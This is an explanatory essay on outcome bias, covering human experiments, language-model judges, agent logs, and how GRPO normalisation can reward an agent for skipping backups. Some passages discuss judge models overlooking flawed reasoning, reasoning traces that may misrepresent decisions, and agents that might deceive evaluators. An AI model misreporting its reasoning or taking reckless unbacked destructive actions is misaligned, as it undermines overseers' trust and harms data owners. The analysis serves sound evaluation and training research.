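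The method has limits, because a developer can copy a test server but can't always restore a live website, other people's edits, or the state of a network at a particular moment. When only one run is available, as with most accidents in real use, people have to judge the agent as they would a driver, from one result and whatever they can learn about the choice from the record.

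## When is a result good evidence about the decision, and do judges lean on it too much?

Someone judging a driver or an AI agent after an accident usually knows less about the circumstances of the choice than the driver or agent did, and more about what happened next. Baron and Hershey start from this difference to work out when a result is fair evidence about the decision. They divide the relevant information into three classes: actor information, which only the decision-maker had when choosing; judge information, which only the judge has when evaluating the decision, and which normally includes the result; and joint information, which both have.

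A result comes after the choice, so it can't make the choice better or worse, but it can be evidence of what the person choosing knew. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation and the patient dies. A judge who doesn't know what the surgeon knew about the risk has some reason to suspect that it was high and that the surgeon knew this. Now suppose the judge knows that the risk of death was 8%, and that the surgeon knew this and nothing else relevant. Some patients will die at that risk however sensibly surgeons choose, so the judge learns nothing new about the decision from the death.

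Baron and Hershey accept even crude inferences from results when the judge has little other information. If all we know is that a space shuttle was lost, they think it reasonable to presume, until we learn more, that somebody made a bad decision.

Results can also be evidence about the odds, which matters for the next decision but not for the last one. In Baron and Hershey's example, drawing a red card from a deck of unknown composition is a reason to think that it contains many red cards, but you learn nothing about the odds by drawing one from an ordinary deck and putting it back. The 2% risk in the server example might be more like the unknown deck. If that estimate came from one loss in 50 earlier clean-ups, another loss would raise it to 2 in 51, or about 3.9%. The agent should use the new figure next time, but it did not have that figure when it made the earlier decision.

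### What a clean run is worth

Suppose an agent either always makes a backup before a clean-up or never does, and the judge thinks these equally likely. The judge sees only whether the company lost data. Assume for now that a backup always prevents a loss, so a careful agent has a clean run every time and a careless one has a clean run 98 times in 100. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent skips backups, given one clean run, is

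(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.49 / 0.99 ≈ 49.5%

The calculation is easier to repeat with odds. The odds that the agent is careless start at 1 to 1, and every clean run multiplies them by 0.98.

| What the judge has seen | Odds that the agent skips backups | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 clean run | 0.98 to 1 | 49.5% |
| 10 clean runs | 0.82 to 1 | 45% |
| 100 clean runs | 0.13 to 1 | 12% |
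| 1 loss | Certain | 100% |

So a clean run is very weak evidence of care, because a careless agent nearly always has one too. It takes 146 clean runs in a row to bring the probability that the agent is careless below 5%, whereas one loss is enough to show that it is. Baron and Hershey remark that we don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. This asymmetry is a reasonable excuse for that habit, which can look like prejudice.

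The certainty in the last row depends on the assumption that backups never fail, but in practice they sometimes do. If one backup in 100 is unusable, a careful agent loses data in 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 of its runs. A loss is then 100 times as likely from a careless agent as from a careful one, and the probability that the agent was careless, given a loss, is 99%.

The judge's conclusion should also depend on how likely carelessness seemed before the loss. If only one agent in 1,000 skips backups, the same loss raises the probability that the agent was careless to about 9%. A judge with good reason to think an agent is careful should first look for another explanation, such as a faulty backup system.

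Even when a result is good evidence about a choice, it isn't part of what made the choice good or bad. As in the epistemic argument about the two drivers, a judge who learns that two agents both skipped the backup no longer has a reason to think worse of the one that lost the data.

### When a result deserves weight

People who take results into account may therefore be reasoning well. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticised research on the subject for not showing that the people it studied were biased. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that this criticism relied on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of inferring P from "if P then Q" and Q. He also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without deciding whether doing so is a bias.

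A good result raises the probability that a decision was good whenever that result is more likely after a good decision than after a bad one. How much the probability rises depends on the ratio between those two likelihoods. In the server example the ratio is barely above one, because the clean-up usually turns out well even without a backup. Lipshitz is right, though, that a judge can't conclude a decision was probably good just because good decisions usually turn out well and this one did.

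The ratio can also be reversed, so that a good result is evidence of a bad decision. Suppose a judge saw the agent's points, and not just whether the data survived. The highest possible score is 10, and only an agent that skipped the backup can get it, so a score of 10 would prove that the decision was bad.

Economists have a precise rule for when an extra piece of evidence is worth using. Bengt Holmström set it out in 1979, and it became known as the informativeness principle. In his model, an employer can't observe how hard an employee works, but can observe signals, such as sales, that depend partly on effort and partly on chance. Pay should depend on an extra signal only if that signal carries information about effort that the employer's other signals don't already carry. Let x be the signals already in use, y the extra one, and a the employee's effort. The extra signal is worthless if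 the probability of seeing both can be split into two factors,

f(x, y | a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

because effort then affects only the factor that contains x alone. Making pay depend on y would add risk without adding information, and an employee who dislikes risk would want compensation for it.

Results are most useful where the other records are poor. Let x be the log of a clean-up and y the survival of the data. If the log reliably shows whether the agent made a backup, the survival of the data adds no evidence about that. But suppose the log wrongly shows a completed backup in one out of ten runs where the agent made none, and that one real backup in 100 is unusable. A judge who starts at even odds and sees a completed backup in the log should put the probability that there was no backup at about 9%. If the data is then lost, that probability rises to 91%.

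Holmström's principle is about incentives, though, not about what anyone deserves. In his model, the employer can predict how hard a given pay scheme will make the employee work, so a bad month doesn't show that the employee was lazy. The employer still pays less for a bad month, because otherwise the employee would have no reason to make an effort. So a good argument for paying people by results need not be an argument for thinking worse of people who were unlucky.

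### Do people give results too much weight?

To show that people rely too much on results, an experimenter has to make sure the result provides no evidence about the quality of the decision. Baron and Hershey tried to do this by giving participants all the relevant information the decision-maker had, including the probabilities. If the result still changes how people rate the decision, they show what is now called outcome bias.

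Outcome bias differs from hindsight bias, which is overestimating, after the event, how likely the result had seemed beforehand. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975 by telling people how a situation had ended and asking what probability people who didn't know the ending would have given it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities that people who didn't know the ending actually gave. Hindsight bias can make a decision look worse by making its risk look larger, but outcome bias can do so even when everyone agrees about the risk.

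In the first of Baron and Hershey's five experiments, 20 students rated medical decisions on a seven-step scale from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that keeps him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. Across the seven matched pairs of cases, they rated the decision 0.70 points higher after a success than after a failure.

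The same students saw both versions of each case, spaced widely apart in the questionnaire. They rated the success higher in 44% of pairs and the failure higher in 9%, and gave equal ratings in the rest. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the design probably understated the effect. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher.

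Baron and Hershey's third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. This mostly removes the worry that the students may have assumed the physician knew something more, because real medical cases are never so simple. In the experiment, a man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, 40 participants rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The result mattered even when he turned the gamble down: taking the $200 was rated 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

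In the fourth experiment, which returned to medicine, Baron and Hershey this time told participants that the physician knew nothing more than the participants did and would not perform the operation. They also left out the ratings of people who thought outcomes should count. A small bias remained, 2.9 points on the 60-point scale. The participants also expected physicians whose patients did well to be more competent in future. One person explained that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions", as if luck were a lasting trait.

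In the last experiment, the unlucky person decides better. Each of 111 students imagined that another student was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" whose mix of colors was unknown. In two of the four versions, the other student draws from the mystery deck first and then switches to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. So the student who loses on the first draw makes the better second choice. But after two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the other student decide for them and one became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

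Baron and Hershey offer several explanations for the bias. People may overapply the usually reliable rule that bad results are a sign of bad decisions. A death may also draw attention to the arguments against operating, which were just as strong beforehand. The second experiment tested this by asking 41 people how much each argument mattered. The operation's result shifted their answers when a physician had made the decision, but not when the patient had, so attention can explain only part of the bias.

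*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with a much larger sample and an analysis plan registered in advance. The 692 participants, recruited online, each read only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The difference was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did, which are large effects for psychology. Even after a failure, the average rating was slightly above zero, so people did not on the whole consider the decision a mistake.

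The replication shows more clearly that the effect exists than that it is an error. Nearly all of Baron and Hershey's students said that outcomes shouldn't count, but when Aiyer and colleagues asked four groups whether they should, the average answer in every group was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Some participants may have been thinking of possible outcomes, which certainly should count. The 44 people who leaned towards saying that the outcome shouldn't matter also showed the bias, with averages of 1.71 and 0.96, but the estimate from so few people is imprecise.

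Participants had to confirm that they knew the 8% figure, but in the scenario the physician could have known more, for instance about this patient's heart. The larger effect for physicians fits the idea that some people inferred from the failure that the physician had missed a warning. The roulette experiment is therefore better evidence of a real bias, although it is smaller and older. Aiyer and colleagues also point out that neither study included a group that learned no outcome, so we can't tell how much success raises ratings and how much failure lowers them.

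### Comparing the two cases side by side

Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery studied moral judgments rather than ratings of decision quality. They found that most people who considered a lucky and an unlucky agent together judged them equally blameworthy and their actions equally wrong. Opinions about punishment depended more on the result. When each person saw only one of the two cases, the result affected every kind of judgment. This seems to be mostly because people who read about a bad result thought it had been more likely, so they considered the agent more careless and blamed him more.

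This suggests that much of what looks like a belief in moral luck is hindsight bias. People who see only one case have to estimate how risky the behaviour was, and knowing the result distorts their estimate. Seeing both cases makes it obvious that the risk was the same.

Some evidence suggests that hindsight does not explain the whole effect. Baron and Hershey describe an earlier study by Mitchell and Kalb, in which nurses read about poor nursing, such as leaving a bed rail down. When the patient fell out of bed, the nurses judged a fall more probable and their colleague more responsible. But once the result was held constant, the two judgments were not significantly related. In the roulette experiment, participants knew the exact odds, so hindsight had little to distort. Both biases probably contribute, with hindsight having a larger effect when the risk is vague.

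The people in these experiments were all judging other people. They might rely on results more when judging an AI agent, since most of them have little idea what information such an agent has. By Baron and Hershey's standard, that would be partly reasonable, because the agent would have more of the relevant information that its judges lack.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use language models to grade the work of other models, so it matters whether these judges have the same biases. There is little direct evidence. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight well-known biases, but not for outcome bias or hindsight bias. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) reran eight psychology experiments on four models, including GPT-4. One experiment was about hindsight in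 judgments of legal responsibility, and according to *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), the models showed a much larger effect than people do. Those models are several generations old, and the result may not hold for current ones.

A more recent experiment shows that telling a judge the result changes how it rates the work. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,255 runs in which agents wrote tests for known software bugs. A good test fails while the bug is present and passes once the bug is fixed. A judge model, Qwen3 32B, read the record of each run and rated the quality of the work. Yan and colleagues compared its ratings with a hidden check that used the real fix. Given one run that passed the check and one that did not, the judge rated the passing run higher about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they also told the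 judge whether the test had run and failed on the unfixed code, the figure rose to 83%.

The judge's instructions were to rate the work, not to predict anything, so its ratings of the process had included information about the result. Only a test that ran and failed on the unfixed code could pass the hidden check, and of the 722 tests that met this condition, 208 passed. The verdict was real evidence, and using it made the ratings more accurate, so this isn't the same as outcome bias. But a developer who already knows the verdict wants the rating to add information about the process, and if the judge knows the verdict too, its rating may largely repeat it.

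Nakayashiki's design is closer to Baron and Hershey's, although he studied how agents learn from a result rather than how they rate a decision. Some agents write themselves a lesson after each run and read it before the next. Nakayashiki built 256 imaginary tasks, each with a choice between two tools that cost the same. A log of several hundred runs showed that one tool succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. He also scripted a previous run in which an agent had picked one of the tools, and he set the result to either a success or a temporary failure. A model wrote a lesson from that run. Then a fresh session of the same model, given the full log, picked a tool for the next run.

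One more failure hardly changes such a log. The success rate of a tool with 270 successes in 300 runs falls from 90% to 89.7%. But when the better tool had failed by chance and the model read the lesson written from that failure, it switched to the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note instead. The log already contained every observation in the lesson, so by the informativeness principle the lesson should have made no difference.

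Some of those switches may have been reasonable. Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and the effect in those logs was about 4 percentage points. The effect was about 18 points in the other half, where a recent failure could have been a sign that the tool was currently broken, much like drawing a black card from the mystery deck. The 4-point effect is therefore the better measure of how much the models responded to luck they should have ignored.

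The effect varied widely between the 11 models. It was clear in six, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, and reached 35 points in one. It was below 10 points in the five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The way developers ask for lessons may contribute. Nakayashiki used the instructions from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system, which has separate instructions for successes and failures. After a failure, the model has to write "concrete, actionable recovery procedures", which doesn't suit cases where the agent did nothing wrong. Adding three sentences that told the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand cut the switches from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using a single instruction for both results, which allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change, cut them to 3.1%.

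When the worse tool had succeeded by luck, the lesson from that run had almost no additional effect on the next choice. In this experiment, at least, models were more likely to abandon a good decision after bad luck than to adopt a bad one after good luck.

### What a log adds, and what it leaves out

Judges of AI agents have a big advantage over judges of drivers, because a log can record every file the agent read, every command it ran and every reply it received. The judge can then share much of the information the agent had. If the log shows that the agent found no copy of the data and deleted the files anyway, a judge can criticise the choice without knowing how it turned out.

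*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. It simulated a customer-support desk and inserted single faults into otherwise correct runs. In one type of fault, the agent issues a refund without checking that the customer is eligible. At full price, the refund is still the right amount, and the customer gets the same reply as in the correct run. This is much like skipping the backup when the data survives.

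A judge model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply could not detect the four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct versions of the same runs exactly as often because the text it read was identical. With the full log and an instruction to check each step, the same model caught all 200 of these faults and raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs.

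Those 100 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that if only 5% of real runs were faulty, a judge with that rate would be right about little more than half of the runs it flagged. The judge was told to check the steps, and it often failed to check the reply itself. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to some replies. The judge caught one of these promises every time, but the other three only once in 42 cases. A smaller model was useless even with the full log, because it flagged every correct run.

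Yan and colleagues also found that a log's usefulness depends on which judge reads it. Given the visible verdict and the cost of a run, ratings from four judges with between 4 and 14 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size) added no detectable information. Ratings from the 32-billion-parameter judge did add some, but simple counts, such as how often the agent had run its own test, captured most of it. Hiding all the tool outputs from this judge had no clear effect on its accuracy. This isn't very reassuring, since the judge may have been relying on the agent's own account of its work.

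Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this trace can show what a list of commands leaves out. For example, it might show that the agent considered making a backup and judged the risk to be one in 10,000. But the trace helps only if the judge uses it. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, describe a bias called fallacy oversight, in which a judge ignores broken reasoning because the final answer is correct. To test for it, they take two correct answers to a question, break the reasoning in the one the judge ought to prefer, and check whether the judge's choice changes. The test doesn't involve luck, but a judge that fails it would probably also overlook the recklessness of a plan that happened to work.

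The trace may also be misleading. Mohammadi notes that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it actually decided. Much as people do, an agent could settle on skipping the backup first and, as a result, write that the risk is tiny. A log also doesn't contain everything the model learned in training, so a judge may not be able to tell whether the agent knew that such clean-ups often go wrong.

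Baron and Hershey observe that results are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. Results are also especially useful for judging an agent whose explanations nobody can check. If the agent's log is incomplete too, the judge can again only count clean runs and losses. Even after a hundred clean runs, there is still a 12% chance that the agent never makes a backup.

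## Does training on results reward lucky bad decisions?

A judge who gives a result too much weight makes one wrong assessment, whereas training on a run that skipped the backup without losing data makes the agent more likely to skip it again. But training combines many runs, including the rare ones that lose data, and together they can still teach the agent to make backups. Whether they do depends on how the training method turns scores into policy changes, and one common step in GRPO can teach the agent to skip backups instead.

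### What one run does to the policy

GRPO belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods. In their basic form, these change the policy after each run in proportion to

Σₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) × (Gₜ − V(sₜ))

where the sum covers every step t of the run.

- πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy takes action aₜ in situation sₜ. θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
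- ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to adjust the parameters to make that action more likely.
- Gₜ is the return, the total reward from step t onwards. Earlier rewards don't count, because the action could not have affected them.
- V(sₜ) is the baseline, the return that the policy gets on average from that situation.

The difference Gₜ − V(sₜ) estimates the action's advantage, which is how much better the action does than the policy's average in the same situation. The update makes the action more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative.

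An estimate from a single run includes that run's luck. In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021) give the example of Alice, who plays badly in a football match with children she has just met. Her teammate Megan turns out to be a strong player and scores the winning goal. If a win counts as +1 and a defeat as −1, Alice's expected score before the match was 0, so her estimated advantage is +1. Training would make everything she did more likely, including her mistakes.

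The same thing happens on the server. Suppose the agent currently skips the backup half the time, so its average score is 0.5 × (−10.2) + 0.5 × 8 = −1.1. Suppose a single parameter controls the choice, and raising it makes skipping more likely. With the usual formula for turning the parameter into a probability, the first factor in the update is 0.5 when the agent skips and −0.5 when it backs up.

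| What happens | Probability | Return minus baseline | Push towards skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips, data survives | 49% | 11.1 | +5.55 |
| Skips, data lost | 1% | −998.9 | −499.45 |
| Backs up | 50% | 9.1 | −4.55 |

So nearly every run that skips the backup pushes the agent towards skipping again.

### Why the average update is still right

Weighted by their probabilities, the three pushes come to

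0.49 × 5.55 − 0.01 × 499.45 − 0.5 × 4.55 = −4.55

and the average update therefore makes skipping less likely. This result doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. The average policy-gradient update always points in the direction that raises the expected score fastest, however much luck there is in individual scores.

That direction is the right one only if the score measures what matters. If the grader checks only disk space, more runs will teach the agent to skip backups more reliably. The developer also has to collect enough runs for the rare losses to appear, and keep those losses in the training data. Training only on successful runs would remove the evidence against skipping backups.

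The baseline doesn't change the average. Without it, the three pushes would be +5, −500 and −4, and their average would still be −4.55. This is because V depends on the situation and not on the action the agent then takes, so its effects on the pushes cancel out on average. A baseline does remove some luck, but not luck that comes after the choice. If some servers are easier to clean than others, V is higher for the easy ones, and the agent gets no credit for having drawn one.

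Because of this remaining luck, training needs more data. The pushes in the table have a standard deviation of about 50, so it takes roughly 480 runs for the expected average push to be two standard errors below zero. If each run's reward were instead the expected value of its choice, every push would be exactly −4.55, and one run would be enough.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for answers that are simply right or wrong. The proof assumes that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, and that the method compares large groups of answers. Suppose that sound reasoning is right 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 60%, and that the model produces equal amounts of each. The average score is 0.75, so a right answer has an advantage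 of +0.25 and a wrong one −0.75, whichever kind of reasoning produced it. Faulty reasoning then averages 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.75 = −0.15, against +0.15 for sound reasoning. Training therefore makes faulty reasoning rarer overall, even though it reinforces the 60% of faulty attempts that reach the right answer.

The first assumption fails in the server example because skipping the backup usually scores higher. An agent can learn from its scores that skipping is worse only if a large loss counts for more than a small gain.

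### Eight runs, with and without division

For its baseline, GRPO uses the mean reward of the group of runs it is comparing. The standard version, as Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) set it out in *F-GRPO*, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

advantage of run i = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The division keeps updates at a similar size whether a task's scores are large or small, which sounds harmless.

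In an invented example, four runs of the clean-up skip the backup and four make one. The chance that none of the four skipping runs loses data is 0.98⁴, or about 92%. When none does, each skipping run earns 10 and each careful run earns 8, so the mean is 9. Each skipping run then has an advantage of +1 and each careful run −1, a gap of 2 points in favour of skipping.

If one skipping run loses the data, the mean becomes (3 × 10 − 1,000 + 4 × 8) / 8 = −117.25. That run has an advantage of −882.75, the three lucky ones have 127.25 each, and the careful runs have 125.25 each. The lucky runs still do slightly better than the careful ones, but the four skipping runs have an average advantage of −125.25, which is 250.5 points below that of the careful runs.

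The standard deviation is 1 in the group without a loss and about 334 in the group with a loss. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves the gap at 2 in the first group and shrinks it from 250.5 to 0.75 in the second.

| Losses in the four skipping runs | Probability | Gap in favour of skipping, mean only | Gap after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2% | +2 | +2 |
| 1 | 7.5% | −250.5 | −0.75 |
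| 2 | 0.23% | −503 | −1.15 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.003% | about −757 | about −1.55 |
| **Weighted average** | | **−18.2** | **+1.8** |

When only the mean is subtracted, the average gap favours backing up by 18.2 points, which is the difference between the two choices' expected values. After dividing by the standard deviation, it favours skipping by about 1.8 units, so training would on average teach the agent to skip. The sign is the same for any other mix of the two choices in a group of eight. Some programs calculate the standard deviation with n − 1 instead of n, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does, which changes the 1.8 to 1.7.

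The division causes this because a loss increases the standard deviation it is divided by. In a group of eight, a single run can never have a normalised advantage below −√7, or about −2.65, no matter how bad its result. If the penalty for losing the data were a billion points instead of a thousand, the average gap would still favour skipping by about 1.8. The division can also inflate small gains. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that when a group contains only two different rewards, the normalised advantages don't depend on how far apart they are. If skipping saved a hundredth of a point, it would get the same +1 in the groups without a loss.

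The problem is clearest in the smallest possible group, which has two runs. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that normalisation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. A run that skips the backup scores higher than a careful one 98 times in 100, and how much lower it scores in the other two makes no difference.

Very large groups avoid the reversal, because nearly all of them contain some losses. In the server example, a group split evenly between the two choices would need about 250 runs before the average gap favoured backing up. Plyusov and colleagues note that very large groups often take too much computing to be practical, and much of their testing uses groups of eight.

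They also derive the chance that a group gives the agent something to learn but misses a rare event. Their concern is rare correct answers, but the formula works equally well for rare losses. If the agent skips half the time, a group of two runs has a 49% chance of containing both choices and no loss. The chance is 92% with eight runs and 72% with 32. Groups of a practical size may therefore be among the worst for this purpose, since small groups often contain only one of the two choices and large ones are more likely to include a loss.

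If all eight runs skip the backup, there is a 0.98⁸ ≈ 85% chance that none of them suffers a loss. Every reward is then 10, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing. The other 15% of groups hardly help, because all eight runs made the same choice and their advantages add up to zero. The updates to that choice cancel, and training penalises only whatever else was different about the unlucky run. An agent that has stopped making backups therefore can't relearn the habit from such groups, whether or not advantages are divided by the standard deviation. Some developers discard groups whose rewards are all equal, but for right-or-wrong rewards *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) finds that this introduces its own bias, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales that bias but doesn't remove it.

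### The same distortion in trained models

The experiments closest to this calculation involve forecasts, where chance decides the outcome. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to estimate the probability of an event and rewarded them based on the probability they had assigned to the actual outcome. The reward was a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for reporting one's true probability.

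Their first test used 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. With standard GRPO, the model gave the lowest available probability, 1%, whenever the true probability was below one half, and the highest, 99%, whenever it was above. The average difference between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies was 0.24 with standard GRPO and 0.002 without the division. They then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, on real laboratory data to predict whether disrupting a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. The models were about equally good at guessing which outcome was more likely, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the fault.

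The cause is the same as on the server. Scores differ little when the expected outcome happens, because most forecasts score well, but they differ widely when the unexpected one happens, because overconfident forecasts score very badly. Dividing by the spread therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence much more than the reward for it. Bereket and Leskovec also prove that subtracting the mean without dividing by the spread avoids this problem. In a group of G runs, it shrinks the average update to (G − 1)/G of its proper size, or seven-eighths for eight runs, but doesn't change its direction.

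Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extended this work to questions with several possible answers. They show that, in very large groups, the division moves the target of training from the true probability q(k) of each outcome k to something proportional to

q(k) / (σₖ + ε)

where σₖ is the spread of the forecasts' scores when outcome k occurs. Suppose one outcome has a 70% chance and another 30%, and scores vary twice as much when the second occurs. The forecasts would then drift towards 0.7 to 0.15, or about 82% and 18%. Depending on the spreads, the error could also make forecasts too cautious.

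Ye and colleagues tested this on GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters that searched news articles before forecasting real events. Under both scoring rules they tried, the version with division was about as accurate as the version without it but made worse probability forecasts, mostly because it was too confident. The effect is therefore unlikely to be limited to small models or simulated questions. However, neither team trained an agent to avoid rare disasters, so the reversal in the server example is still only a calculation.

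For pass-or-fail tasks, the division is often reasonable. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) accepts this, but notes that with finer scores, the division can make a group scoring 0, 0.5 and 1 look like one scoring 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. In its experiment, rewards rose faster and peaked higher without the division. Removing the division is easy, and forecasting researchers increasingly do so. Developers whose agents can cause rare, severe failures have even more reason to remove it.

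### Can training separate skill from luck?

Even when the average update is right, it can take many runs to average out the luck. For years, researchers have tried to reduce the number needed through better credit assignment, which means working out how much each action contributed to the reward that followed.

Mesnard and colleagues' Counterfactual Credit Assignment lets the baseline use information from after the choice. Once the match is over, Alice knows that Megan is a strong player. A team with Megan usually wins, so a baseline that uses this information would be close to 1, and Alice's advantage would be close to 0. In the update, V(sₜ) becomes V(sₜ, Φₜ), where Φₜ summarizes what happened later.

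The summary must contain no information about the action. Otherwise the baseline can account for the action's effect, every advantage shrinks to zero, and the agent learns nothing, as if every result were due to chance. To prevent this, a second network predicts the action from the summary, and training penalises the summary whenever it improves the prediction. If the summary and the action are independent, the average update stays correct and the advantage estimates vary no more than before.

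In one of Mesnard and colleagues' tests, an agent had to pick up a key in one room, collect ten apples in the next and open a door in the last. Opening the door earned 1 point. Each apple was worth 1 or 10 points, and chance set that value once for the whole run. An ordinary method needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, because the points from the apples obscured the single point from the door. The new method learned much faster. In a simpler test with very little noise, it did worse than the ordinary method because it counted some of the agent's own effect as chance.

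A hindsight baseline would help less on the server. Suppose the log always contains enough to tell whether the clean-up destroyed data, since an agent with a backup would have had to restore it. If the clean-up was harmless, the baseline is 9, the average of 10 and 8, so the advantage of a lucky skip falls from 11.1 to 1. It is still positive because skipping did give the better result in that run. The number of runs needed falls only by half, from about 480 to about 240, because nearly all of the evidence against skipping still comes from the rare destructive clean-ups.

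Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, come closer to scoring the decision itself. They imagine that chance is a second player, "nature", who moves after each of the agent's actions. Leaving out the discount they apply to later rewards, they show that

return = V(s₀) + Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) + Σₜ B(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

V(s₀) is the policy's average return from the start. A is the advantage of the agent's action, which they call skill, and B is how much better or worse nature's move was than its average, which they call luck. For the agent that skips half the time, this gives the same luck terms as the earlier breakdown of a run's score, and adds a figure for skill:

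| What happens | Average | Skill | Luck | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips, data survives | −1.1 | −9.1 | +20.2 | 10 |
| Skips, data lost | −1.1 | −9.1 | −989.8 | −1,000 |
| Backs up | −1.1 | +9.1 | 0 | 8 |

Both runs that skip the backup get the same score for skill, as they should. But nobody gives the agent these numbers. Pan and Schölkopf's method has to estimate them from recorded runs, and to separate out the luck it also needs a learned model of how likely each outcome of an action is. An agent that has never seen a loss would estimate the skill of skipping at above zero. So the method can make better use of past runs, but it can't detect a risk that none of them revealed.

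### The SkillLuck test

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, replay each run with some of its actions changed. The replay reuses the original's luck wherever it is in the same situation and takes the same action, and draws fresh luck everywhere else. The difference between the two returns shows how much the changed actions mattered. To divide the credit, they use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each member of a team the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the team could have assembled. They prove that these credits give the same average update as the original rewards, so the method changes how fast an agent learns without changing what it is learning to do.

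Under these rules, a lucky skip on the server would again receive a credit of 1. Half of the replays would skip again and keep the observed 10 points, and half would back up and score 8, so the run scored 1 point more than the average replay. A skip that lost the data would receive −504. The average of the two credits, weighted by their probabilities, is −9.1, the same as Pan and Schölkopf's score for skill. But the credit for a single run measures what the action caused, which can be good even when the decision was bad.

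The SkillLuck test is a small artificial task of 100 steps, with two possible actions at each step. The first action chooses a branch. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the agent earns 1 point or nothing. On the luck branch, the agent earns either about 1 point or nothing, with equal probability, whatever it does later. The best policy is to choose the skill branch and take the right last action, which earns 1 point, compared with an average of half a point on the luck branch.

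Li and colleagues compared their method with two standard ones, PPO and REINFORCE, and with eight earlier credit-assignment methods, including one by Mesnard and colleagues. They trained an agent with each method 50 times, from different random starting points. A run succeeded if the agent's rate of choosing the best actions stayed above 90% for 200 attempts in a row.

Without added noise, several other methods matched or beat the new one. Li and colleagues then added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the rewards. Over 100 steps, this builds up to a standard deviation of roughly 30 points, compared with a difference of half a point between the branches. With this noise, their method did better than all the others, and PPO and REINFORCE failed. We would expect this pattern if the advantage comes from cancelling luck, because the replay shares much of the original's noise and subtracting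 one from the other removes the shared part.

The contrast was greater in a second test, where only the first of 100 actions mattered and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. The new method succeeded in all of 1,000 training runs, REINFORCE in about 58% and PPO in about 5%. REINFORCE's 58% is unimpressive with only two actions to choose between, and Li and colleagues attribute it to random drift.

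Both tasks suit the method unusually well, since very few actions matter and most of the noise is unrelated to those actions. They are also "tabular", meaning a computer can list every possible situation in a table. Li and colleagues leave even standard video-game and robotics benchmarks to future work. Their method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and each replay takes about as much computation as another run. In a third test, with 16 replays per run, it needed fewer original runs than rival methods but not less simulation overall.

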